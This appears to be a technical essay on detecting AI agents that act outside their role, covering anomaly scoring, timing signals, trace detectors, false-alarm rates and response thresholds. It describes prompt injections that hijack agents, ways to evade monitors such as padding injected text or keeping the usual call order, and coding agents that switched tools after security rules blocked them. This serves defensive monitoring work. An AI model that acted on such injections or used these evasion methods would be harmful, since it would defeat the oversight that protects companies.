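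A score for agents could treat the current task as part of the role, which Facade cannot do for people because it lacks that information. The task could come from the agent's plan or its assignment. *BekchiAI* (2026), a platform for monitoring agents, compares the tools an agent planned to use in each session with those it used, and lists the unplanned and missing ones. If all 300 reads of the licence repository in the invented company came from licence audits, the lift would be above 15 for "legal agent on a licence audit" and zero for "legal agent on a contract review". The lawyer's assignment is a safer basis than the agent's own plan, because a prompt injection can change the plan.

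Facade's filter discards an odd access when similar accounts do the same thing, since an attacker is unlikely to control several employees. This assumption is weaker for agents. Ten copies of the contract-review agent may all read the same supplier's template, and one hidden instruction in it could send all ten to the code host. The filter would then discard the alerts the company needs. For agents, similar behaviour should count as reassuring only if it comes from agents with different configurations and different input.

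Scoring access this way also depends on reliable attribution. Facade's performance clearly declined when at least 1% of the pairs labelled as real were random. Kantchelian and colleagues compare this to logs that attribute 1% of events to the wrong person, which they say would generally be unacceptable. A company whose agents share a service account could easily exceed that error rate, and would have to give each agent its own identity before such a model was worth training.

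### Tests on agents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of Facade's method on AI agents. The closest work is *TraceAegis* (2025), which classifies an agent's whole sequence of tool calls as normal or abnormal, using only the calls' inputs, outputs and order. A company can collect these at a network gateway without seeing the agent's instructions or reasoning, which makes the method practical for agents bought from a vendor. Facade, by contrast, can judge a single access by who else uses the resource.

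To tune the filter and the grouping, Google created 100 synthetic attackers by inserting a random employee's accesses into another employee's records, and measured how highly Facade ranked the result. A company could run a small test like this on its agents by inserting a few of a coding agent's repository reads into the contract-review agent's records and counting how many harmless cases an analyst would have to review before reaching the inserted reads. These would be easier to detect than a real attack, since a careful thief would choose files closer to the agent's usual work. The test would still show whether owners, requesting users or tasks are the best substitute for colleagues.

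## Judging the hour of an access and the actions around it

The scores discussed so far barely depend on when an access happened. The hour is much weaker evidence for an agent than for an employee. Few employees read source code in the middle of the night, so an analyst who sees a repository read at 03:00 will probably notice the hour first.

An executive of the vendor Exabeam argues in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that activity at 3 am is not inherently suspicious for an agent, which may legitimately run around the clock, and would compare the activity with that agent's own history. Hunt, who speaks for Securonix, puts more weight on timing. Hunt lists work at unusual times among the changes that may deserve attention, along with larger retrievals, unfamiliar repositories and rarely used tools, and says such changes can become meaningful when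 viewed together. The two positions are compatible, since a changed schedule can support other evidence even if night work is normal. Both companies sell behaviour analytics and neither article gives test results, so a company has to work out for itself how much the hour of an access helps detection.

### What starts an agent's work

Whether an hour is unusual depends largely on what started the task:

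| Trigger | Example for a legal agent | Expected hours | What would look odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Copying new contracts into a search index every night | A narrow band, such as 02:00 to 04:00 | A run in the afternoon, or two in one night |
| User | A lawyer asks for a contract review | The lawyer's working day | A request in the middle of the lawyer's night |
| Event | A supplier uploads a draft | Whenever suppliers work | A run with no upload before it |
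| Continuous | Watching for changes in regulations | All hours equally | A gap, or a sudden change of pace |

The 03:00 review of a supplier's draft could have an ordinary cause. In winter, 03:00 in London is 11:00 in Singapore, so a supplier there may have recently uploaded the draft. Or a lawyer may have queued the review before going home. In that case, the detector should check the hour of the lawyer's request, because when the agent starts the review depends on the queue.

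Detectors often ignore what triggered an access. One method Canale tested on the simulated technology company summarised each account's activity hour by hour. Its features included the share of events outside 07:00–20:00, which for a single hour shows little more than whether it was day or night. Canale also trained one model for each type of account, so services that run at night shared a model with services that run by day.

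### Hours on a 24-hour circle

Ordinary arithmetic can give wrong results for clock times on either side of midnight. Subtracting 00:30 from 23:30 gives 23 hours, although the times are one hour apart, and averaging 23:00 and 01:00 gives noon instead of midnight. Statisticians therefore place the times on a circle, where each hour covers 15 degrees, then measure gaps the shorter way round and calculate averages on the circle too.

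Even a circular average misleads if an agent does two kinds of work at different hours. Suppose a legal agent, smaller than the one in the earlier examples, has 600 tasks on record. Of these, 300 are nightly ingestion runs, which copy new contracts into a search index and start at evenly spread times between 02:00 and 04:00. The other 300 are lawyers' requests, spread evenly between 08:00 and 18:00. The circular average of all 600 start times is about 06:00, when this agent has never started a task. A detector should therefore record the share of tasks that start in each hour rather than only their average start time.

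The shares below include one imaginary task for every hour of the day, so that an hour without any tasks gets a low probability instead of zero:

| Compared with | Tasks | Started between 03:00 and 04:00 | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 600 | 150 | 24% |
| Nightly ingestion runs | 300 | 150 | 47% |
| Lawyers' requests | 300 | 0 | 0.3% |

Suppose this agent reads a source code repository just after 03:00. The hour looks normal across all its tasks because it is one of the agent's two busiest, but it is very unusual for a task triggered by a lawyer's request. An ingestion run would explain the hour but not the action, since those runs copy contracts and don't need to open repositories. The detector therefore has to compare both the hour and the action with tasks that had the same trigger.

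The estimate of 0.3% is rough. Even if 1% of lawyers' requests came at 03:00, a sample of 300 could plausibly contain none. The method also gives 19:00 the same 0.3% as 03:00, although it is not unusual for a lawyer to stay an hour late. Spreading each recorded task over the neighbouring hours on the 24-hour clock would correct this.

Time zones can make a regular schedule look irregular. Sharif's AEBA draft requires timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no summer time, so a job that starts at 02:00 London time appears to move by an hour twice a year. A detector can avoid this by converting the timestamps of scheduled jobs to the scheduler's time zone and those of requests to the requesting user's. AEBA's baseline can include a schedule by hour and weekday, but the draft's formula for scoring an event has no component for it, so an implementer who wants the score to reflect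 the hour has to add one.

### Combining the hour with other signals

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal supports one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | out-of-role access) / P(signal | legitimate access)

A ratio above 1 makes out-of-role access more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. Suppose the suspected cause is a stolen token, and a thief is equally likely to use it at any hour. The chance that an access falls between 03:00 and 04:00 is then 1/24, or 4.2%. Compared with the 0.3% for lawyers' requests, the ratio is about 13.5. Compared with the 24% for all tasks, it is only 0.17, so a detector that ignored the trigger would count the hour as evidence that the read was legitimate.

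The ratio also depends on the suspected cause. A prompt injection takes effect when the agent opens the supplier's draft, so the malicious reads happen at the same hours as ordinary reviews. The ratio is then close to 1, so the hour is almost irrelevant.

To combine several signals, a detector can multiply their ratios:

final odds = initial odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

This is correct only if the signals are independent within each group, so that among legitimate accesses, for example, one signal does not make another more likely. Signals from agents are often not independent. Suppose 1% of a legal agent's legitimate tasks are licence audits. In each audit, the agent opens the code host, uses a code-search tool and reads more than 20 files, and it does none of these things in its other legitimate tasks. Suppose half of all out-of-role cases show all three signals and the other half show none.

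Each signal then has a ratio of 50% / 1% = 50. Multiplying the three gives 125,000, but the combined ratio is still 50 because the three signals always appear together. If one task in 10,000 is out of role, a task showing all three signals has about a 0.5% probability of being out of role, whereas the mistaken calculation gives about 93%.

The hour can add information here, because lawyers assign licence audits during the day like any other work. If the suspected cause is a stolen token and the task is supposedly a lawyer's request, the ratio of 13.5 raises the probability of a stolen token from 0.5% to about 6%. This supports Hunt's view that changes matter more in combination. But "03:00" and "no user present" should not count as two signals, since few users are present at that hour.

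Sharif's draft leaves the implementer to deal with signals that are not independent. It scores an event with a weighted combination of the event rate, the mix of event types, the choice of tool and the comparison with peers. In one example, a shopping agent typically makes purchases of around $40. A prompt injection makes it attempt a $5,000 payment 15 times in 30 seconds, to a new recipient and through a payment channel it seldom uses. The event rate jumps and payments rise from 40% to 100% of events. Both changes come from the same repeated payment, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. The alert is justified here anyway, but a legitimate batch of payments would cause the same two changes.

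A company can avoid double counting by measuring how often the whole combination of signals occurs in legitimate tasks. It can also group related signals and count only the strongest in each group, much as Google's Facade does with accesses to similar resources. Few companies have enough confirmed out-of-role cases to estimate how often a signal occurs in them, so that part of each ratio is usually an assumption.

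### Learning the order of actions

The Exabeam executive also recommends checking whether an agent's sequence of actions fits its objective, because individually legitimate actions can do harm in combination. For example, reading a repository may be legitimate during an audit, and commenting on a draft is part of a review. But an agent that does both in one task could leak source code if the supplier can see the comments.

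A simple sequence model predicts the next action from the previous ones. Canale tested a version that raised an alert when an event was not among the ten most likely to follow the previous two. It checked an event only if it had already seen the preceding pair at least 20 times. The model detected events in an unusual order but raised many alerts. It also ignored the time between events, so a company that wants to check both order and timing needs a separate signal for each.

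The order of actions alone may be a weak signal for agents that choose their own steps. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) summarised the traces of coding agents as state machines, which map the steps an agent can take from each point, and scored departures from them. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.75 on one set of traces and 0.65 on another. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad trace scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. These results are for detecting failed tasks, and misuse may be easier or harder to detect.

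### How TraceAegis works

*TraceAegis*, which researchers at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group published in October 2025, adds conditions on the content of each call. It works in five steps:

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools records the calls made during normal tasks.
2. An algorithm assigns each tool a level, starting from the tool's earliest position in any trace and adjusting until the levels are consistent across all traces. Tools that the agent uses in either order end up on the same level.
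3. The algorithm splits each trace into execution units, which are short sequences with one tool per level. Suppose an agent in a clinic looks up a patient's symptoms, gets recommended departments and fetches checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry. This trace becomes two units, one for each department.
4. A language model turns each unit into a rule with conditions on the tools' arguments, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges rules for the same sequence of tools, for example into "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
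5. When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and checks whether each unit has occurred before. If all of them have, a language model checks whether the arguments meet the conditions. TraceAegis flags the trace if either check fails.

For the contract-review agent, a normal unit might be opening an assignment and the draft, reading the standard terms and adding a comment. If the agent reads repositories through a separate tool, the 03:00 read creates an unfamiliar unit and fails the first check. If it reads contracts and code through the same tool, only the second check can detect the difference.

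The second check is lenient because the language model is instructed to accept two sets of conditions if at least one item in each is similar, and to tolerate extra items. A call that requested a contract and a repository together might therefore pass.

TraceAegis doesn't use the time of day. Like other baselines, it would flag the first licence audit and accept a needless nightly repository listing that was in its training traces. New traces cannot correct the second error, because they add accepted relationships between tools but never remove old ones.

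### Results and false positive rate

TraceAegis presents two test scenarios. In the first, a clinic's agent directs patients to one or more of 18 departments. In the second, a car manufacturer's agent determines the item type, budget size and purchasing method, then submits a purchase request. Each scenario has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces contain an unfamiliar sequence, for example because a user asked the agent to search for sensitive files. The other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

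The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy but no false positive rate. The missing figure follows from the others. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found 289 of the clinic's 300 abnormal traces. Its precision was 96.7%, so there were about 299 alerts, of which 10 were false. Accuracy, the share of all traces classified correctly, was 96.5%. These figures fit together only if the test contained 300 normal traces:

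(289 + 290) / (300 + 300) = 96.5%

TraceAegis therefore flagged 10 of 300 normal traces, or 3.3%. The other 1,000 normal traces presumably served as training data. The same calculation for every model gives:

| Model used by TraceAegis | Clinic: recall | Clinic: normal traces flagged | Purchasing: recall | Purchasing: normal traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 93.3% | 21 of 300 (7.0%) |
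| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 23 of 300 (7.7%) | 93.3% | 18 of 300 (6.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96.7% | about 25 of 300 (8%) | 93.0% | 37 of 300 (12.3%) |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-001 | 94.0% | 47 of 300 (15.7%) | 86.3% | 3 of 300 (1.0%) |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 93.3% | 108 of 300 (36.0%) | 71.3% | 65 of 300 (21.7%) |

TraceAegis flagged roughly 3% to 8% of normal traces with the two best models. These rates are uncertain. For example, 10 out of 300 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 6%. All five models are old by December 2026 standards, and newer ones might do better.

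The researchers also asked each language model to judge the traces without TraceAegis. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B found only 49% to 78% of the abnormal traces this way, far fewer than with TraceAegis, but they also raised fewer false alarms in three of the four comparisons. In the clinic, for example, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly flagged about 6 normal traces without TraceAegis and 23 with it.

When the researchers removed the step that splits traces into units in the clinic scenario, the share of normal traces flagged rose from 3.3% to about 49% with DeepSeek-V3, and from 7.7% to about 74% with GPT-OSS-120B. Without the split, the language model merged visits to different departments into a single muddled rule.

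In the purchasing scenario, TraceAegis with either of the two best models found all 150 unfamiliar sequences but only 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with the wrong content. An attacker who keeps to the agent's usual order of calls therefore has a better chance of going unnoticed.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis inside a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent normally collects context, prepares it, analyses code, runs checks and writes a report. In a controlled environment, testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read. Some made the agent write its report before running the checks, and others replaced an ordinary link to code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted sequence anomalies.

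The paper calls this 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall, because the figure covers only planted anomalies. The paper doesn't report how many normal traces TraceAegis flagged in the company. The agent also followed a mostly fixed workflow, which makes a change in the order of steps easy to notice. An agent that chooses its steps more freely would probably cause more false alarms.

### New tools and missing steps

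*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) criticises TraceAegis for needing labelled templates for each scenario. To use it, a company would have to collect traces it knows to be normal for every agent, and update them when the agent's work changes. The paper also cites another trace detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

New tools can cause similar failures. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* trained a neural network on sequences of tool calls, then hid the tools' names during testing, as if every tool were new. AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.67, and the share of legitimate traces flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. When some names were also hidden during training, that share stayed at 7% or below. On traces from a different benchmark, the original network did no better than chance.

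Attackers can also manipulate some of the features. In the same study, adding 1,200 characters to the text that carried the hidden instruction reduced the network's recall from 68% to zero. The network had learned that tool outputs tended to be short in hijacked traces, a quirk of that dataset. The study did not test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

The trace may also be incomplete. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that records of an agent's calls can omit the actions of helper scripts. If the contract-review agent runs a script that copies ten repositories, its trace may show only a single call to the script. Finding the copies then requires the code host's log or monitoring of the computer running the script.

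### Comparing actions with the task

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 90 studies and classifies nine as anomaly detection. Three of these look for explicit signals, such as unusual features of a trace or repeated calls. The other six use language models to judge an agent's behaviour in context, for example against its task or safety rules. Only four of the nine can work while the agent is still running. TraceAegis, which is not among the nine, combines both approaches by checking the order of calls and then their content.

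The newer methods vary widely. *LumiMAS* (2025) trains a network to reproduce the patterns of normal runs, including their duration, the amount of text processed and the meaning of the agent's outputs, and treats a run as anomalous if the network reproduces it badly. This could reveal that an agent is working strangely, but not whether its task required an access. *ToolSafe* (2026) is closer to the problem of out-of-role access. Before each tool call, a model assesses whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe.

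Methods that check actions against the task may work better in new settings than trained sequence models. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. The model is given the request and the calls but not the tools' outputs, which contain the hidden instruction. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 88.3% of hijacked traces and 3.8% of legitimate ones on one benchmark. On another, it flagged 87.4% of hijacked traces and 31.3% of legitimate ones, a false positive rate about eight times as high.

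One of the strongest newer methods comes from Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, who combine learned sequences with a check against the user's request. Their system records where each argument in a tool call came from, such as the user's request, a trusted source or material that an outsider could have written. It then applies up to three checks:

- A trained classifier considers the order of the calls and the sources of their arguments. It allows a call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
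- For ambiguous calls, the system looks up sensitive values, such as email addresses and account numbers, in a list from earlier legitimate tasks. It allows familiar values from trusted sources.
- A language model judges the remaining calls by comparing them with the user's request. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, for example, the model has to decide whether an unfamiliar account number is part of the bill or part of a hidden instruction.

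Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 3,299 legitimate traces and 2,081 traces of successful attacks from seven agents. On average across the agents, it blocked 96.8% of the attacks and 3.6% of the legitimate traces. Only 3.1% of the decisions needed the language model, which keeps the system fast. The system blocked more legitimate traces, between 6% and 8%, for the GitHub and shopping agents, which often use legitimate values from text that outsiders wrote.

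The system may perform worse in a company than it did in these tests. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled attacks, which few companies have, and reused the same attackers' goals across many user tasks. The system also relies partly on the agent to report where its arguments came from, although it checks some of these reports against the original text. The language model could still accept a fake invoice that looks genuine.

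The system's main limitation for the 03:00 reads is that it checks only calls that change something or send something out. It uses earlier reads only as context for those checks. It could stop the contract-review agent from emailing the source code to a supplier, but not from reading the repository first. A company could extend the checks to reads, but would have to retrain and retest the classifier, because agents read far more often than they write. The company would also need to know the assignment behind each read, which the code host's log usually lacks.

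## False alarms, alert thresholds and responses

Google's Facade wrongly flagged as few as three legitimate events in a million, while TraceAegis with its two best models flagged roughly 3% to 8% of normal traces. The share of a company's alerts that are real also depends on how often agents act outside their role, which probably happens rarely compared with their legitimate work.

### The base-rate problem

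The base rate is the share of all accesses that are real problems. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of accesses that are real problems and cause an alert. The denominator adds the share that are legitimate but still cause an alert. When b is tiny, these false alerts make up most of the denominator unless f is tiny too.

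*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the base-rate fallacy to computer security. The fallacy is to overlook how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it. The paper illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

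Axelsson imagined a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, with two intrusions of ten records each. Even a detector that caught both intrusions could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless events if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The record and intrusion counts were plausible assumptions, not measurements. In a longer version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared this limit with published tests and found that the anomaly detectors' false alarm rates were at least ten times too high. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

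The same calculation works for AI agents. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 accesses a day, of which five are real problems, and the company can choose between a sensitive detector and a strict one:

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| Real problems flagged per day | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| False alerts per day | about 1,000 | about 3 |
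| Precision | 4 of 1,004 (0.4%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The number of accesses, the number of real problems, both recall figures and the 0.1% are invented. The 0.0003% is Facade's lowest rate, but Facade flagged only one of 980 attack events at that rate, so combining it with 40% recall is very optimistic.

The strict detector gives analysts a list they can finish, but it misses three problems a day, compared with one for the sensitive detector. The missed problems are probably the least obvious ones, such as an agent reading a single repository close to its usual work. The company may not notice them, because reviewing alerts measures precision but not recall. To measure recall, it would have to find the problems that caused no alert, and a random check of 10,000 accesses would most likely contain none of the five problems.

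The false-alarm figures also depend on whether we count accesses or tasks. If the million accesses belong to 10,000 tasks and five of those tasks are bad, a detector that matches TraceAegis's best result in the clinic test would flag about 330 legitimate tasks and nearly all of the bad ones. Only about 1.4% of its alerts would be for bad tasks, although TraceAegis achieved 96.7% precision in a test where half the traces were abnormal.

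Analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for each serious alert, according to a user study in *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a system for investigating attacks. At that pace, the sensitive detector's alerts would take 167 to 335 hours a day, enough work for 21 to 42 people on eight-hour shifts. The strict detector's alerts would take 50 to 100 minutes a day. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, though other reported volumes are much higher.

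### Alert quality at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports how a detector for AI agents performed in real use at Uber. The detector monitors coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code on employees' computers and processes more than 10,000 sessions a day. One language model screens every session and passes anything doubtful to a second model, which investigates and can look up a tool's source code, known attack techniques and company policies.

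On a benchmark of 302 tasks, the system detected 28 of 42 attacks and flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks. At Uber, analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were benign true positives, mostly caused by Uber's security testers.

The two results are compatible. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1% would have a reasonable chance of flagging none of 260 harmless tasks, yet it would flag about 100 harmless sessions a day at Uber. Li and colleagues add that they designed the benchmark to cover many kinds of attack, not to match how often each occurs. Most false alerts came from long, complicated sessions, such as those analysing large codebases.

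A precision of 34% is still far better than the sensitive detector's 0.4%, probably mainly because Uber's most frequent real problem, passwords or keys leaving the company's network, was common. Achieving 34% precision would be much harder for rare problems, such as a legal agent reading source code. Even the real alerts caused difficulties, because there were too many credential alerts to review by hand and the credentials had often leaked before the alerts appeared.

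Uber therefore added a check that looks for credentials in a prompt and can block the prompt before it leaves the computer. It correctly identified 206 credentials and raised six false alarms. The check works well because passwords and keys have recognisable patterns, whereas the text of a repository request does not show that the request is out of role.

### Coding agents that trigger rules for attackers

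Agents can also set off alarms that companies installed long before they had agents. For *When AI agents look like attackers*, the security vendor Sophos examined seven days of data from June 2026 on coding agents running on its customers' Windows computers. It counted the machines on which its rules had blocked an agent's action. Credential access accounted for 56.2% of that count, and execution (running code in ways that attackers do) for 28.8%.

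The most common credential rule blocks programs that use a built-in Windows function to decrypt passwords and other secrets stored by a browser. One agent triggered it while using an add-on that automates web browsing. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was correct, which makes the alert a benign true positive as the term is used here.

In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the genuine Python installer from Python's own website using certutil, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. Sophos blocked the download. The agent tried several variations over about ten minutes, then switched to a second tool, bitsadmin, which Sophos also blocked. Sophos notes that switching tools after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. If the code host had refused the contract-review agent's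 request and the agent had tried another route, its persistence alone would therefore be weak evidence of an attacker.

These shares are not false positive rates, which would require the number of legitimate actions that Sophos's rules checked and the number they flagged. The 56.2% is a share of the machines with a hit, and it does not show how many machines that was or how many others had no hits. Sophos also could not establish whether every action was harmless. Cursor, for instance, tried to install a script that would run at startup, and Sophos never saw what the script contained. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) adds that the data come from one vendor's customers and do not represent the whole industry.

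Sophos recommends adjusting some detection rules for known agents but leaving others unchanged, such as those for decrypting stored passwords, which is risky whoever does it. It has already adjusted one rule, more than five years old, that looked for a text-formatting trick attackers used to disguise commands. AI agents had started formatting harmless commands in a similar way.

### Reducing the number of alerts

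A company can make a long list of alerts manageable without replacing its detector, but each way of doing so hides some real problems.

If the sensitive detector's 1,004 alerts come from 80 agents, **grouping them by agent** leaves analysts with 80 cases to review. Grouping works best when alerts cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) provides some evidence that they do, from a test of a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state) used to catch calls that leak information. The paper reports that about 69% of task runs would have contained at least one flag if each call had independently had a 5% chance of being flagged. The actual share was 59%, so the flags clustered, though not strongly.

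When alerts are grouped by agent, an analyst can wrongly close a whole group after finding a harmless explanation for one alert. If the contract-review agent performs an approved licence audit and also reads the billing code on a thief's behalf, the analyst may attribute both to the audit. Grouping by task would separate them, provided the logs identify the task. An attack spread over many agents is harder to spot with either grouping, because each group contains only one or two alerts.

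**Requiring several signals.** Suppose a second detector also has 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. If an alert requires both, recall falls to 64%, but only about one legitimate access a day triggers an alert. But real detectors often make the same mistakes. If the second detector also flags a fifth of the first detector's false alarms, about 200 false alerts a day remain.

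Corroborating evidence seems to reduce false alarms. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an AI detector for general security threats that had a precision of 80.1% on 1,088 alerts graded by customers. Precision was 81.0% for activity after a break-in, which usually leaves more supporting evidence, and 72.9% for the break-in itself. The overall precision is high partly because the detector works on security incidents, where attacks are much more common than in ordinary activity.

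Requiring two signals before raising an alert misses problems that produce only one strong signal, such as theft from a single repository during a normal review. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, 24% of the calls the probe flagged were real leaks. At strict settings, requiring a text-based detector to flag the same call discarded leaks that the probe had caught, because the text-based detector missed most leaks. A company can limit this loss by also raising an alert on one very strong signal, such as access to source code and a supplier's draft under the same token.

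**Weighting by sensitivity.** Analysts can rank alerts by multiplying the probability of a real problem by the possible loss. An alert with a 0.5% probability and a possible loss of $100,000 has an expected loss of $500. It ranks above one with a 5% probability and a possible loss of $1,000, which has an expected loss of $50.

The ranking depends on labels that may be missing or wrong. If nobody has marked the "billing-engine" repository as sensitive, the 03:00 reads may rank near the bottom of the list. Attackers also use unimportant files to reach important ones, for example by finding a password in an old configuration file. Analysts should therefore check a few random alerts from the bottom of the list each week.

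An exception stops a detection rule from raising alerts in certain circumstances, such as during a licence audit. Companies seldom seem to remove the exceptions they add. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public library of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years after they were added.

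Maintainers did not remove exceptions any faster when the rule was the library's only one for an attack technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this is because people usually review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exception prevents that alert. Their data cover a shared library, so the exceptions that companies write for themselves may last longer or shorter.

If an exception has an expiry date, nobody has to remember to remove it. The licence-audit exception could expire after five working days, like the permission it accompanies. Until then, a thief who reads the same repositories will not trigger an alert, and an exception that somebody renews automatically is as bad as a permanent one. Exceptions can also be worded too loosely. Any program could satisfy 64.1% of the Sigma exceptions based on file locations or names by choosing a suitable filename. An exception for any task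 that the agent labels "audit" would have the same weakness, so the exception should depend on the approved assignment.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

A security team that is unsure about an alert can interrupt the agent or let it continue. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real problem, C the cost of wrongly interrupting legitimate work, and L the loss that an interruption prevents if the problem is real. The expected cost of interrupting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of letting the agent continue is p × L. Interrupting is therefore the better choice when

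p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived this kind of threshold for any decision with two possible errors. Such a threshold can justify acting on a suspicion that is probably wrong, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Suppose L is $20,000. If an interruption pauses one contract review, C might be $200, and the threshold is 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. If it stops every review on the night before a major deal closes, C might be $5,000, and the threshold rises to 5,000 / 25,000, or 20%.

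An alert from the sensitive detector has on average a 0.4% chance of being real, which is below both thresholds. If the company paused a review for each of these 1,004 alerts, it would lose $200,000 in legitimate work to prevent $80,000 in losses. An alert from the strict detector has a 40% chance of being real, which is above both thresholds. Even at $5,000 per mistaken pause, the company would lose $15,000 to prevent $40,000 in losses. It could also use both detectors, interrupting only when the strict one raises an alert and keeping the sensitive one's alerts as leads.

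C and L are easy to underestimate. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) applied a similar cost analysis to intrusion alarms in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*. Their C includes both the investigator's time and the degraded service that users experience meanwhile, and their L includes the cost of restoring the system. Canale and Soulis point out that a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but that the burden changes when an innocent employee has to acknowledge a notice. They expect a detector that interrupts every software build to lose users' trust within a day.

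L also falls over time, because an interruption cannot undo a leak. If most of the source code has already left the company, stopping the agent might prevent only $2,000 of further damage. The threshold for a $200 interruption is then 9%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies for how long to wait before responding, since most alarms are false but ignoring alarms makes a detector useless.

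Ulvila and Gaffney also show how costs affect the choice of detector settings. They used a simulated day on an Air Force network, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, and assumed that missing an intrusion cost 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The lowest-cost setting for one detector caught 72% of intrusions and wrongly flagged 0.015% of harmless sessions, so about three-quarters of its alarms would have been false.

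### Turning scores into probabilities

The formula requires a probability, and an anomaly score usually isn't one. Some detectors produce a probability, but it can be badly wrong if their training data contained too many attacks. Suppose a detector learned from equal numbers of good and bad accesses and gives an alert a 90% probability of being a real problem. Elkan shows how to correct this probability for a different base rate. With five real problems per million accesses, the corrected probability is about 0.0045%.

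A more practical method is to use past reviews to estimate the chance that an alert is real. If analysts reviewed 200 alerts with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and found four real problems, the next alert in that range has about a 2% chance of being real. With so few cases, this estimate is rough. A company should keep separate counts for different kinds of agents where it can. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recording how many false alarms and missed problems an organisation tolerates, and recalibrating thresholds on a schedule and after events such as a model update.

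Analysts also make mistakes when they review alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, cites operational data showing that experienced analysts typically recognise 85% to 90% of real alerts and reject 70% to 80% of false ones. If analysts achieved those rates on the sensitive detector's output, they would pass on three or four real problems and 200 to 300 false alarms, so only 1% to 2% of the alerts they passed on would be real. One quick review therefore doesn't justify a disruptive response unless the detector was already fairly precise.

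### Five responses to the 03:00 reads

A company can choose milder responses than stopping the agent. The same formula helps to choose between two responses if C stands for the extra cost of the stronger one when the access is legitimate, and L for the extra loss it prevents when the problem is real. The table applies this to invented figures for the contract-review agent:

| Response | Cost if the access was legitimate | Loss prevented if the problem is real | Better than the previous response when p exceeds |
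|---|---|---|---|
| Log the access and keep the evidence | $0 | $0 | – |
| Ask the requesting user | $10 | $5,000 | 0.2% |
| Require approval for further repository reads | $200 | $12,000 | 2.6% |
| Remove the agent's access to the code host | $1,000 | $16,000 | 17% |
| Suspend the agent | $5,000 | $20,000 | 50% |

Suspension is the best choice only when the probability is above 50%. It is better than doing nothing at any probability above 20%, but removing access to the code host prevents most of the same loss for a fifth of the cost.

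The probabilities in this example are also invented. When the alert arrives, the analyst sees that the agent has never opened the code host before in 18,000 tasks, that no licence audit is open, and that the agent used the same token for the repository and a supplier's draft. The analyst puts the probability of a real problem at 2%, since an over-broad search is still the most likely cause. The analyst first saves the trace and the draft, which takes almost no effort now and may be impossible later.

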